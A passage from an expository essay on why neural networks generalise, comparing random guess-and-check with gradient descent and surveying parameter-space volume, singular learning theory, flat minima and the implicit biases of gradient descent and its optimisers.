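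Ebtekar and colleagues cite this study among findings that random search generalises well. Random sampling did far better than chance, at 75.0% against 10%, but it did worse than gradient descent in every case that Pakman and colleagues tested, whether gradient descent used small batches or the whole training set. The study therefore supports the prior as an explanation of why networks beat chance, but leaves a substantial role for training in how well they perform.

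It also doesn't fully reconcile the earlier experiments. Yang and colleagues found typical solutions as good as those of SGD, but no result in the table shows equal performance. Pakman and colleagues would have to extrapolate beyond 600 images to reach it, and on MNIST the error ratio is moving away from it. Their networks were also small and had binary weights, unlike most networks in use. They chose such networks to make the volumes measurable and don't claim to model large-scale training.

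### A case where guessing provably fails

These experiments gave different results for width. Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect on guess and check, whereas in five of the six comparisons by Pakman and colleagues, the wider network did slightly better than the base model under random sampling. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied width and depth in a problem simple enough for proofs.

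The task is to recover an unknown matrix, or table of numbers, from measurements that are each a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many matrices fit. The unknown matrix has low rank, which means that its rows are all combinations of a few rows. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the top row of a rank-one 2 × 2 matrix is (1, 2) and the bottom row starts with 3, the last entry must be 6, whereas it could be any number without the restriction on rank.

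In matrix factorisation, the learner represents its answer as a product of several weight matrices. This amounts to a neural network without activation functions, although Alexander and colleagues also allow some between the matrices. The number of matrices is the depth, and the size of the inner ones is the width. Guess and check draws all the weights at random until the product matches the measurements to within a fixed tolerance. The test then covers only directions that the measurements leave completely undetermined, like the unseen rows in the 7-bit problem.

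Guess and check gets worse with width. As the width grows, each entry of the product matrix becomes a sum of more random terms, and the entries approach independent Gaussian variables. In the limit, three entries of the 2 × 2 matrix give no information about the fourth, so guess and check does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, its advantage over such a draw shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

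An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent succeeds in a case that this result covers, where the network has two weight matrices, no activation function and small starting weights, and the measurements are suitable. Together, the two results prove that a network in this setting needs gradient descent to generalise. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first formal proof of its kind.

Guess and check generalises better as depth increases. A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them together compounds the difference. If each multiplication stretched one direction twice as much as the rest, ten multiplications would stretch it about 1,000 times as much. A deep random product is therefore close to rank one, so most products that match the measurements are close to the unknown matrix. The probability that guess and check fails to generalise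 falls at least as fast as one over the depth.

The proofs make different assumptions:

- **Width.** The activation function must be antisymmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. This includes tanh and having no activation function at all, but excludes ReLU. The tolerance on the training data must also stay fixed as the width grows, so a stricter tolerance at each width might still give good results.
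- **Depth.** There must be no activation function, and the unknown matrix must have rank one and a fixed size. The measurements must roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, and the random weights must be Gaussian, with the product rescaled to a standard size.

Neither result gives the constants in its formula, so neither predicts what happens at a particular width or depth. The team checked the trends by running both methods on rank-one 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements. Guess and check got worse as width increased and better as depth increased, including with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that the proofs do not cover. With ordinary ReLU, guess and check needed too many draws to be feasible.

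The failure at large width may not occur with images. In the matrix problem, a wide random network's outputs in the test directions are unrelated to its outputs on the training data. But a wide random ReLU network usually gives related outputs for similar images, so selecting networks that fit the training images also constrains their outputs on new ones. This is why Mingard and colleagues could get good results from infinitely wide networks on MNIST.

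The benefit of depth depends just as much on the task. A deep random product is biased towards matrices of rank one, and the unknown matrix happens to have rank one. If the unknown matrix had high rank, the same bias would make the right answer harder to guess. In Peleg and Hein's experiments on image classification, depth made guess and check worse.

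## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Both guess-and-check and the Wang–Landau algorithm are too slow for networks of realistic size. Researchers instead start from weights found by gradient descent and measure how far the weights can move before the network behaves differently. This gives the volume of a single region of parameter space, whereas P(f) includes every region that computes f.

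A region is large if the weights can move in many directions with little effect on the output. Some directions have no effect at all. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) worked with a set of handwritten digits in which several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels make no difference. In other directions, a change in one weight cancels a change in another.

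### Two losses on a square

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. Its loss could be a² + b² or (ab)², both of which are zero at (0,0). The first is below 10^(−4) only inside a disc of radius 0.01, whose area is about 0.0003. The second is below 10^(−4) wherever ab lies between −0.01 and 0.01. This region is a cross along both axes, because either weight can take any value if the other is close enough to zero. Its area is 4 × 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 0.22, which is over 700 times the area of the disc.

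The second loss is for a tiny network that multiplies its input x by weights a and b. If the right output is always zero, the squared error at x = 1 is (ab)². If the right output is x/2, the error is (ab − 1/2)², and the area where this is below 10^(−4) is about 0.028. At this tolerance, the zero function therefore takes up about eight times as much of the square as the function x/2, purely because of how the network combines its weights.

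### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how such volumes shrink as the tolerance gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum. For smooth enough losses, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state the law as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

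when ε is small. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The table adds a third loss, a², which leaves b completely free.

| Loss | Area below 10^(−4) | Area below 10^(−6) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 1 | 1 |
| a² | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (ab)² | 0.22 | 0.03 | 1/2 | 2 |

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Free directions make it smaller.

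The theory treats learning as Bayesian. After n examples, it multiplies the prior density at each setting of the weights by e^(−nL), where L is the average loss on those examples. Within a region, this factor stays near its maximum only where the loss is within about 1/n of its minimum, and the volume law says that such settings fill a volume of roughly n^(−λ). The region's share of the posterior is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy,

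F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region. Regions with lower free energy get more of the posterior.

Suppose one region has λ = 10, and another has λ = 30 but a loss lower by 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the better fit lowers the second region's free energy by 10, while its larger λ raises it by 20 × ln 1,000, or 138, so the first region has the lower free energy. The two effects balance at just under 20,000 examples. With 100,000, the reduction is 1,000 and the increase is only 230, so the second region has the lower free energy. Murfet and Troiani (2025) point out in *Programs as Singularities* that a wrong solution with a small λ can therefore dominate a correct one until there is enough data.

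For a Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the theory also predicts that the excess loss on fresh examples is about λ/n. The small Inception network had 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training images. If λ were half the number of weights, λ/n would be about 16, whereas guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only ln 10, or about 2.3. The formula can therefore explain good generalisation in such a network only if λ is far smaller than half the number of weights.

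### Flat minima and rescaling

The idea that volume matters for generalisation is older than its use with neural network priors. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that flat minima, where moving the weights a little hardly raises the loss, generalise well. The weights at a flat minimum can be stored with fewer digits, so the network has a shorter description.

The usual objection comes from Dinh and colleagues (2017), who showed that rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, illustrate this with a network that has two weights in a row. If it outputs abx, the settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both give the output x. Changing the output by 1% takes a change of 0.01 in b at the first setting but only 0.0001 at the second. The second setting is therefore much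 sharper when measured by the steepest direction, even though the function is the same.

Volume is less sensitive to this rescaling. In this example, rescaling stretches the region 100-fold along a and squeezes it 100-fold along b, so its area stays the same. But the two effects cancel only if equal numbers of weights grow and shrink. In a ReLU network, doubling the 1,000 weights leading into some units and halving the 100 leading out leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the region's volume by 2^900. The learning coefficient stays the same even then, because the rescaling changes the constant c and not the exponent. P(f) doesn't change either, since it already includes all the rescaled copies.

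### Estimating the volume

Scherlis and Belrose count a network as similar to the trained one if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' output probabilities, averaged over a set of inputs, is less than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). The region they consider contains every setting of the weights reachable from the trained weights in a straight line without exceeding this limit. They measure its size by the probability that weights drawn at random from the network's initialisation distribution would fall in it.

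The method picks a random direction and searches for the distance r at which the limit is reached. In n dimensions, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions, so rare long directions have a very large effect on that average. With a million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10^4,300 times as much. A sample of a few hundred random directions will almost certainly miss the rare long ones, and the estimate will be far too low.

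Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, then correct the estimate for this. They find these directions from running averages of squared gradients, which the Adam optimiser already stores. The corrected estimate can still be much too low but is very unlikely to be much too high. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^100 is at most 10^(−100).

The estimated probability for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, is 1 in 10^360,000,000. The error in this estimate is unknown, so comparisons between networks are more informative than the figure itself.

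For the main comparison, Scherlis and Belrose trained a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They also trained a "poisoned" version, whose loss had an extra term that pushed it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both networks fitted the ordinary training images equally well, but the poisoned one generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was smaller even when they measured behaviour only on those training images.

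For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on the poison images and on ordinary test images began to diverge sharply. Volume also generally shrinks as a network learns, so a large volume can mean that a network has learned little. The comparison is therefore useful only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

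These volumes also behaved differently from what singular learning theory might suggest. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance, the volume scaled roughly as the tolerance raised to half the number of weights, as it would if the loss curved upwards in every direction. Published estimates of λ are lower than this exponent. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their measure of behaviour has fewer free directions than the training loss, or that the bell-shaped starting distribution cuts those directions off.

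### Why more data can lead to sharper minima

Poisoned networks are an easy test because ordinary training never produces them. Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. They used 500 random directions to measure the region around each network where the loss on a given training set stayed below 0.1.

A fully connected network trained on 60 MNIST images got 67.5% of test images right, and one trained on all 60,000 got 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images. But when Fan and colleagues measured volumes using only those 60 images, the less accurate network had a much larger volume. The same happened on CIFAR-10. So some sharper solutions that fit a small training set generalise much better than the flattest one.

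If volume measures how many constraints the weights satisfy, that would explain why a network trained on 60,000 images has a smaller volume than one trained on 60. It has to classify another 59,940 images correctly, which leaves its weights less freedom. A poisoned network has to misclassify additional images, which also constrains its weights, so its smaller volume may be partly due to having learned more rather than to generalising badly. Fan and colleagues found, however, that adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the volume more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. This is better evidence that solutions which generalise badly tend to have small volumes.

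As the training set grew, the volume around almost every network shrank. Networks trained on little data lost volume fastest once the set included examples they had not seen, and they soon stopped fitting it. Of the networks that still fit, the one trained on the larger set then had the largest volume. On this account, data helps by removing large regions that generalise badly, much as conditioning removes functions from the prior.

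On image tasks, the longest distance r shrank roughly as a power of the number of training examples. The exponent for the MNIST network was −0.18, so 1,000 times as much data reduced r to about 28% of its earlier value. Because the network has about 235,000 weights, the corresponding volume shrank by a factor of around 10^129,000.

The pattern did not hold on two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral called a swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97. With enough data, the trained network sometimes had a smaller volume than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions of the same kind could have a large total volume. This could be true, and the differences were no bigger than those between random starting points. But their explanation makes the volume hypothesis hard to refute by measuring one region at a time, because the hypothesis concerns the total volume.

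Flatness was a worse predictor in the arithmetic task. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the volume shrank steadily. They suggest that the final network implements a simple algorithm that needs precise weights. By contrast, with a fixed set of MNIST images, small batches led to larger volumes and better test accuracy. Flatness is therefore a better guide to differences between training methods on the same data than to the benefit of more data.

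### Does a small λ mean a simple function?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. The theory shows that a Bayesian learner comes to favour regions with a small λ, but it doesn't imply that the parameters in those regions compute simple functions. He gives the example of a polynomial-fitting learner with 15 parameters, and says that one of its more complicated solutions has a smaller λ than a simple one.

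Suppose we change the two-weight network to output g(x) + abx, where g is some complicated fixed function. All the areas stay the same, but the function with the largest area is now g instead of the zero function.

Whether small λ goes with simplicity thus depends on the parameter-to-function map, which the general theorems do not specify. Skalse thinks the two probably do go together in neural networks, but he regards the map's bias towards simple functions as the real explanation and thinks λ adds nothing to it. He also objects that the theorems describe the limit of unlimited data, where older statistical guarantees already explain generalisation.

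Defenders of the theory accept some of this. In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one says that the theory removes most of the mystery about how very large models can generalise at all, which is a different question from why networks do well on real problems. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, similarly suggested that the theory doesn't currently provide what deep learning researchers want.

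Another reply is that Skalse's example has the wrong kind of free directions. In AXRP's *31* (2024), a podcast episode about the theory, the mathematician Daniel Murfet agrees that the rescaling of ReLU weights would be a boring technicality if it were the only symmetry. He is interested in the fact that different regions have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data. In the network that outputs abx, for example, rescaling works for every function the network computes, but only the zero function also allows one weight to vary freely while the other stays at zero.

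A function that a small network could compute should also have a small λ in a larger network, because it leaves the weights of the unneeded units partly free to vary, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem about narrow teachers.

The objection about unlimited data is harder to answer. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay on the theory's limits, warns that its approximations can be very far off for high-dimensional networks with finite data. An example with two weights shows the problem. If the loss is 0.0001 × (a² + b²), λ is still 1, but the area where the loss is below 10^(−4) is 3.14, or 14 times the area of the cross. The constant c matters more than λ until the tolerance falls to about 10^(−6), which corresponds to roughly a million examples, and the cross becomes the larger region.

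### What λ has to do with description length

Urdshals and colleagues proved a direct link between λ and a kind of description length. They consider messages in two parts, where the first part describes a probability distribution and the second uses it to encode the data. A distribution gets a short description if many settings of the weights come close to it. If one of the network's settings gives the true distribution, then for n independent examples there is a code that exceeds the ideal length by

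λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The first part of the message is short for distributions that the architecture makes common, so λ measures simplicity in the network's own code. The theorem does not explain why that code should suit the world.

They also tested whether networks with a smaller λ are easier to compress, using Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. To estimate λ, they let the weights wander randomly near their trained values and measured how much the loss rose on average. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

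Both quantities rise during training, so some correlation would be likely even without a direct link. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to the sampler's settings, and nobody knows the true values for models of this size. The result supports using λ to track how much a model has learned, but it does not show that models with a smaller λ generalise better.

Murfet and Troiani found that λ can also depend on how a program works internally. They studied Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and allowed small random errors in how the machine reads its instructions. Two machines that give the same answers can have different values of λ, because errors in their instructions do different amounts of damage. For one machine that detects the letter A, only four of the 30 possible directions of change affected the loss to second order. Machines that correct their own errors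 can have a smaller λ, even though error correction may make a program longer. So λ is not simply a measure of program length, and it also depends on which machine runs the program.

Standard singular learning theory assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution, which limits what it can predict about inputs from outside that distribution. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, connects the theory with algorithmic information theory, the study of program length, and derives an error bound for Bayesian learning in neural networks. The bound also covers off-distribution inputs.

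If a Bayesian learner gives the correct function a prior probability of p, a standard argument in algorithmic information theory limits its total log loss over any sequence of inputs to at most ln(1/p). Each wrong answer to a yes-or-no question adds at least ln 2 to this loss, so if p is e^(−1000), the learner makes at most about 1,440 mistakes, whatever the inputs are. But all of those mistakes could fall on the unfamiliar inputs. The limit also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer each time and updates, whereas a network with fixed weights can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

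## What gradient descent adds

In most direct comparisons on images, gradient descent did better than random sampling, so the prior cannot be the whole explanation. Training must favour some of the functions that fit the training data more than their share of parameter space would predict. Theorists have found several ways this happens, but nearly all their proofs concern models much simpler than a working network. The evidence for realistic networks consists of measurements that agree with the theory to varying degrees.

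### Maximum margin

A linear classifier, such as a perceptron, separates two classes with a straight boundary. If one such boundary fits the training data, many others usually do too. A boundary's margin is its distance to the nearest training example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, even though the loss has no margin term.

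The theorem holds for any separable data, any starting point and any small enough step size, provided the loss is the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) or a similar one. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term keeps growing, so it eventually determines the direction of the weights.

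This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as the classifier's output on it grows. Suppose the outputs on two correctly classified examples are 10 and 20. The first example contributes e^10 (about 22,000) times as much as the second. If the weights double, the outputs become 20 and 40, and the ratio rises to e^20 (nearly 500 million). Eventually, only the examples nearest the boundary affect the weights, and these examples define the maximum-margin boundary.

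Gradient descent can give different predictions from the posterior. In the earlier two-weight classifier, the output on (1,0) was positive with probability 0.85 under the posterior, but 0.68 when training stopped at the first correct classification. If training continues, the weights keep moving in the direction of the training input, (2,1), and the probability rises to 1.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The distance from it typically shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total. The training loss falls much faster, roughly as 1/t, so the margin can still be improving when the loss is already tiny.

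Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, training error fell from 0.07% to zero and error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while loss on the held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts that loss can rise as error falls in linear models, because growing weights increase the confidence assigned to the remaining wrong answers. But the improvement in accuracy was small, and the theorem does not cover deep networks in which all layers are trained.

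*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, a 2026 paper, describes how Lyu and Li (2020) extended the maximum-margin result to deep homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also found that margins grew in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, a deep network can have many maximum-margin solutions, and Soudry and colleagues expect further biases to select among them.

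*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains the link to generalisation using standard bounds, which show that a classifier with a large margin on its training data does well on new samples from the same distribution. For a linear classifier, the maximum-margin direction also determines the labels of inputs from outside that distribution, but the bounds do not guarantee that those labels are right.

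### Low rank

In matrix factorisation, guess and check provably fails at large widths, while gradient descent can recover the unknown matrix. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) worked out how gradient descent arrives at a low-rank matrix in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*.

A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure how much. Its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Arora and colleagues studied a product of N weight matrices without activation functions, trained with infinitely small steps. They assumed that neighbouring matrices start out balanced in size, which is approximately true when all the weights start near zero. Each singular value σ of the product then changes at a speed proportional to

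N σ^(2 − 2/N),

multiplied by the loss's pull on that singular value.

Suppose two singular values are 0.1 and 0.01, and the loss has the same gradient with respect to both. With one matrix (N = 1), they grow at the same speed. With two matrices, the larger grows 10 times as fast, and with three, about 22 times as fast. If all the singular values start near zero, a few therefore become large while the others have barely changed. If those few are enough to fit the data, training ends with a matrix of nearly low rank.

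In experiments on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10, products of three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much better than products of two when few entries were known. With more known entries, all depths did well.

Many researchers hoped to describe this behaviour as minimising a norm, a measure of a matrix's size. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent from tiny initial values finds the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues found that when few entries were known, gradient descent reached solutions with a larger nuclear norm than necessary but closer to low rank.

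In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) then proved that no norm can explain the behaviour in general. Their counterexample is a 2 × 2 matrix with an unknown top-left entry x. The top-right and bottom-left entries should be 1, and the bottom-right entry should be 0.

The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of its top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two, so every exact fit has determinant −1. With common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive half of the time, and training with infinitely small steps never changes its sign. Suppose it starts positive, and the bottom-right entry has come down to 0.01 while the other two known entries have reached 1. The determinant is then 0.01x − 1, which is positive only if x is above 100. As the fit improves further, x must grow without limit,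 and so must every norm of the matrix.

The matrix also gets closer to rank one. With x = 0, an exact fit has singular values 1 and 1, while with x = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01. Minimising a norm would keep x bounded, but gradient descent moves it towards infinity, so the prediction for the unseen entry becomes more extreme as the training error falls. Razin and Cohen saw the same divergence in experiments with ordinary small steps. Their proof that the loss reaches zero covers only the case of two matrices with a special starting point.

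The divergence weakens if the target value for the bottom-right entry is slightly different from zero. If it is 0.1, for example, a rank-one matrix with x = 10 fits exactly. Razin and Cohen also found that tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a certain kind of nonlinear network, tends towards low rank. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) supports the view that rank grows gradually during training. None of this shows that an image classifier minimises some form of rank, and it isn't obvious how to define rank for one.

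### The effect of finite steps

The results on rank assume infinitely small steps, but real training uses finite ones. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that the size of the steps creates a bias of its own. Let E be the loss, ∇E its gradient and h the learning rate. Gradient descent stays closer to the continuous path of steepest descent on the modified loss

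E + (h/4) ‖∇E‖²

than to the path on E itself. The extra term penalises steep places.

A single weight w with loss w²/2 is enough to check the formula. With h = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9. Descending the original loss continuously for time h multiplies w by e^(−0.1), or 0.9048. The modified loss is 1.05 times the original, so descending it continuously for the same time multiplies w by e^(−0.105), or 0.9003. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to h³, compared with h² for the original loss.

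The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't remove any perfect fits or help training escape from a local minimum. It changes the path that training takes, which can then end at a different fit.

Barrett and Dherin illustrated the effect with the model abx, trained on one example. Larger steps led to solutions with smaller a² + b², where the loss surface is flatter. But every perfect fit has the same product ab and therefore computes the same function, so this bias in parameter space has no effect on predictions.

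Barrett and Dherin tested whether the penalty affects predictions by training five-layer networks on MNIST with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fitted the training data, those trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. Because learning rates have other effects too, Barrett and Dherin also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an explicit gradient penalty added to the loss, which raised test accuracy by more than 12%. This is better evidence that such a penalty can help, though an explicit penalty can be much stronger than the one that finite steps produce.

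The formula applies only to plain gradient descent. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the corresponding terms for Adam and RMSProp involve the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, these terms either penalise that sum or, more typically, make it harder to reduce.

### Does the noise matter?

SGD calculates each gradient from a small batch, so its steps are noisy. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) applies the formula to one step at a time, using the current batch's loss and gradient. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) uses the same method to study how finite steps affect SGD.

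A model with one weight suggests that noise from small batches adds a penalty on weight values where the batch gradients differ. Suppose the gradient is 3 on one batch and −1 on the other. The full gradient is their average, 1, so full-batch training has a penalty proportional to 1², or 1. With small batches, the penalty is proportional to the average of the squared batch gradients, which is 5. The extra 4 is the variance between the batch gradients. If the network fits every example exactly, all the batch gradients are zero and the extra penalty disappears.

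Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested the widespread belief among researchers that this noise was essential to good generalisation. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, they trained modern networks on CIFAR-10 using the whole training set at every step. With explicit regularisation added, full-batch training performed about as well as a strong SGD baseline. They suggest that full-batch training had looked worse partly because researchers had spent far more effort tuning settings for small batches.

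This result shows that noise isn't necessary for generalisation, at least on CIFAR-10. Noise may still have an effect, because explicit regularisation took its place here. The result also isn't evidence against implicit regularisation by gradient descent itself, which full-batch training still uses.

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas and colleagues (2023) studied training that uses each example only once. On image and language data, small batches did not improve generalisation, and their only benefit was that each step took less computation. The noise from small batches may still matter when a network trains on the same examples many times. But Pakman and colleagues also found an advantage of gradient descent over random sampling with full-batch training, so that advantage did not depend on noise between batches.

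### Low frequencies first

Networks trained by gradient descent also learn some parts of a function sooner than others. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks trained to fit a sum of waves with different frequencies fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one.

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) supports this with theory for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The time needed to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k², so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about 100 times as long. If low-frequency waves are enough to fit the training data, the network will use them to fit the data before it has learned much of the high-frequency ones, and the function it learns will vary smoothly between the training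 examples.

How quickly a network learns different patterns depends largely on its architecture, not just on the training algorithm. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that in the infinite-width limit, the strength of the network's fixed features determines which patterns are easiest to learn.

In the 2018 experiments, random changes to the weights also damaged high-frequency components more than low-frequency ones. This suggests that high-frequency functions need more precise weights and so fill less of parameter space. The fact that networks learn low frequencies first therefore doesn't show whether the preference comes from gradient descent or from the parameter-to-function map.

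*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the same preference for low frequencies in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A stronger preference for low frequencies everywhere therefore does not always improve accuracy.

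### Squaring the weights

A small change to the earlier linear model makes gradient descent and random sampling give different answers. To fit its one training example, that model needed 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, and gradient descent from random Gaussian weights sampled its posterior exactly. The change is to set w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and train u₁ and u₂ instead. The model can still express every function it could before, except those with a negative w₁ or w₂.

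Let r = 2u₁² + u₂² − 1 be the error. The gradient of half the squared error is (4ru₁, 2ru₂). With very small steps, the logarithm of u₁ therefore changes twice as fast as the logarithm of u₂. If u₂ triples, u₁ grows ninefold. If both start at a small positive number α, then throughout training

u₁/α = (u₂/α)², or equivalently w₂ = α √w₁.

At the end of training, w₁ cannot exceed 1/2, so w₂ is at most about 0.71α. As α goes to zero, the solution tends to (1/2, 0). Starting from α = 0.1, training ends at about (0.466, 0.068), and from α = 0.01 at about (0.496, 0.007). Arora and colleagues restate a theorem from Gunasekar's team that gives the same limit, the non-negative solution with the smallest w₁ + w₂.

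For random sampling, draw u₁ and u₂ from standard Gaussians and keep only the draws that fit to within a small tolerance, then let the tolerance shrink to zero. The square of a standard Gaussian variable has a density proportional to e^(−w/2)/√w. Multiplying the densities of w₁ and w₂ and substituting w₂ = 1 − 2w₁ gives

p(w₁) ∝ e^(w₁/2) / √(w₁(1 − 2w₁)), for w₁ between 0 and 1/2.

The square root goes to zero at both ends, so the density peaks at 0 and at 1/2. About 18% of the samples have w₁ below 0.05, 23% have it above 0.45, and only 6% fall in the middle tenth of the range. So random sampling usually gives a solution near one of the two ends, but gradient descent from a small equal start always goes to the same end.

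The output on the unseen input (1,0) is w₁, and on (0,1) it is w₂. The table shows the predictions with and without squaring. For random sampling, it gives the mean and standard deviation.

| Method | Output on (1,0) | Output on (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on w, from near zero | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient descent on u, from near zero | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random Gaussian w, conditioned on the fit | 0.4 ± 0.45 | 0.2 ± 0.89 |
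| Random Gaussian u, conditioned on the fit | 0.27 ± 0.18 | 0.47 ± 0.35 |

All four methods output exactly 1 on the training input. On (0,1), gradient descent on u outputs 0, while random sampling of u gives an average of 0.47.

Part of this difference comes from the scale of the weights. Gradient descent started near zero, while the Gaussian had a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of σ, the exponential factor becomes e^(w₁/(2σ²)). At σ = 0.1, this factor is e^25 times larger at w₁ = 1/2 than at w₁ = 0, and the average of w₂ falls to about 0.02, so random sampling nearly agrees with gradient descent. In a ReLU classifier, however, changing the scale of the weights can change what training finds while hardly changing the prior, as in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

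The two gradient descent rows use the same algorithm, data and loss, and both start near zero. Squaring the weights was enough to change the prediction on (0,1) from 0.2 to 0. An optimiser's preference among functions therefore depends on the parameter-to-function map. Razin and Cohen describe it as conventional wisdom that implicit regularisation comes from the combination of an optimiser and a model.

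Lavie and colleagues give another example, in which gradient descent fits a curve with a sum of polynomials. Starting from zero, it finds the fit with the smallest coefficients. Polynomials with large values need only small coefficients, so gradient descent is biased towards them. Rescaling the polynomials therefore changes which curve it reaches, even though the set of possible curves stays the same. With the usual scaling, the bias is towards polynomials of low degree.

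### Does the choice of optimiser change the solution?

The bias also depends on the optimiser, so two optimisers can find different functions in the same model. Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent still approached the same direction when they added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, or used small batches. But a model trained with Adam for two million passes on a simple dataset fitted every example without converging to the maximum-margin boundary. They also cite later work showing that Adagrad's final direction can depend on the starting point and step size.

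The choice of optimiser can change how a classifier labels an unfamiliar input. Suppose a classifier has two weights and its only training example is (2,1), labelled positive. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (2,1). Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so it moves both weights equally, in the direction (1,1), ignoring a tiny constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero. After enough training, both classifiers label the training example correctly. On the input (2,−3), the weighted sum of the inputs has the sign of 4 − 3 for gradient descent and 2 − 3 for Adam, so the first classifier labels it positive and the second labels it negative.

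Measured differences between optimisers have been smaller in realistic networks, as in the MNIST experiments by Mingard and colleagues. But their test images came from the same source as the training images, where the training data constrain a network's outputs more than they do at (2,−3). The optimisers could still differ widely on other kinds of input.

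## Predictions outside the range of the training inputs

Almost all the experiments so far, including the comparison of SGD with the posterior, tested networks on held-out inputs from the same source as the training data. Even in the 7-bit problem, the unseen rows are a random half of all the rows. On off-distribution inputs, SGD may not match the posterior and the same prior could work badly, so extending the account to them requires separate evidence.

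Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation error as a model's average loss on inputs that the training distribution cannot produce. Held-out examples from that distribution therefore do not measure it.

### What the training data fix at a new input

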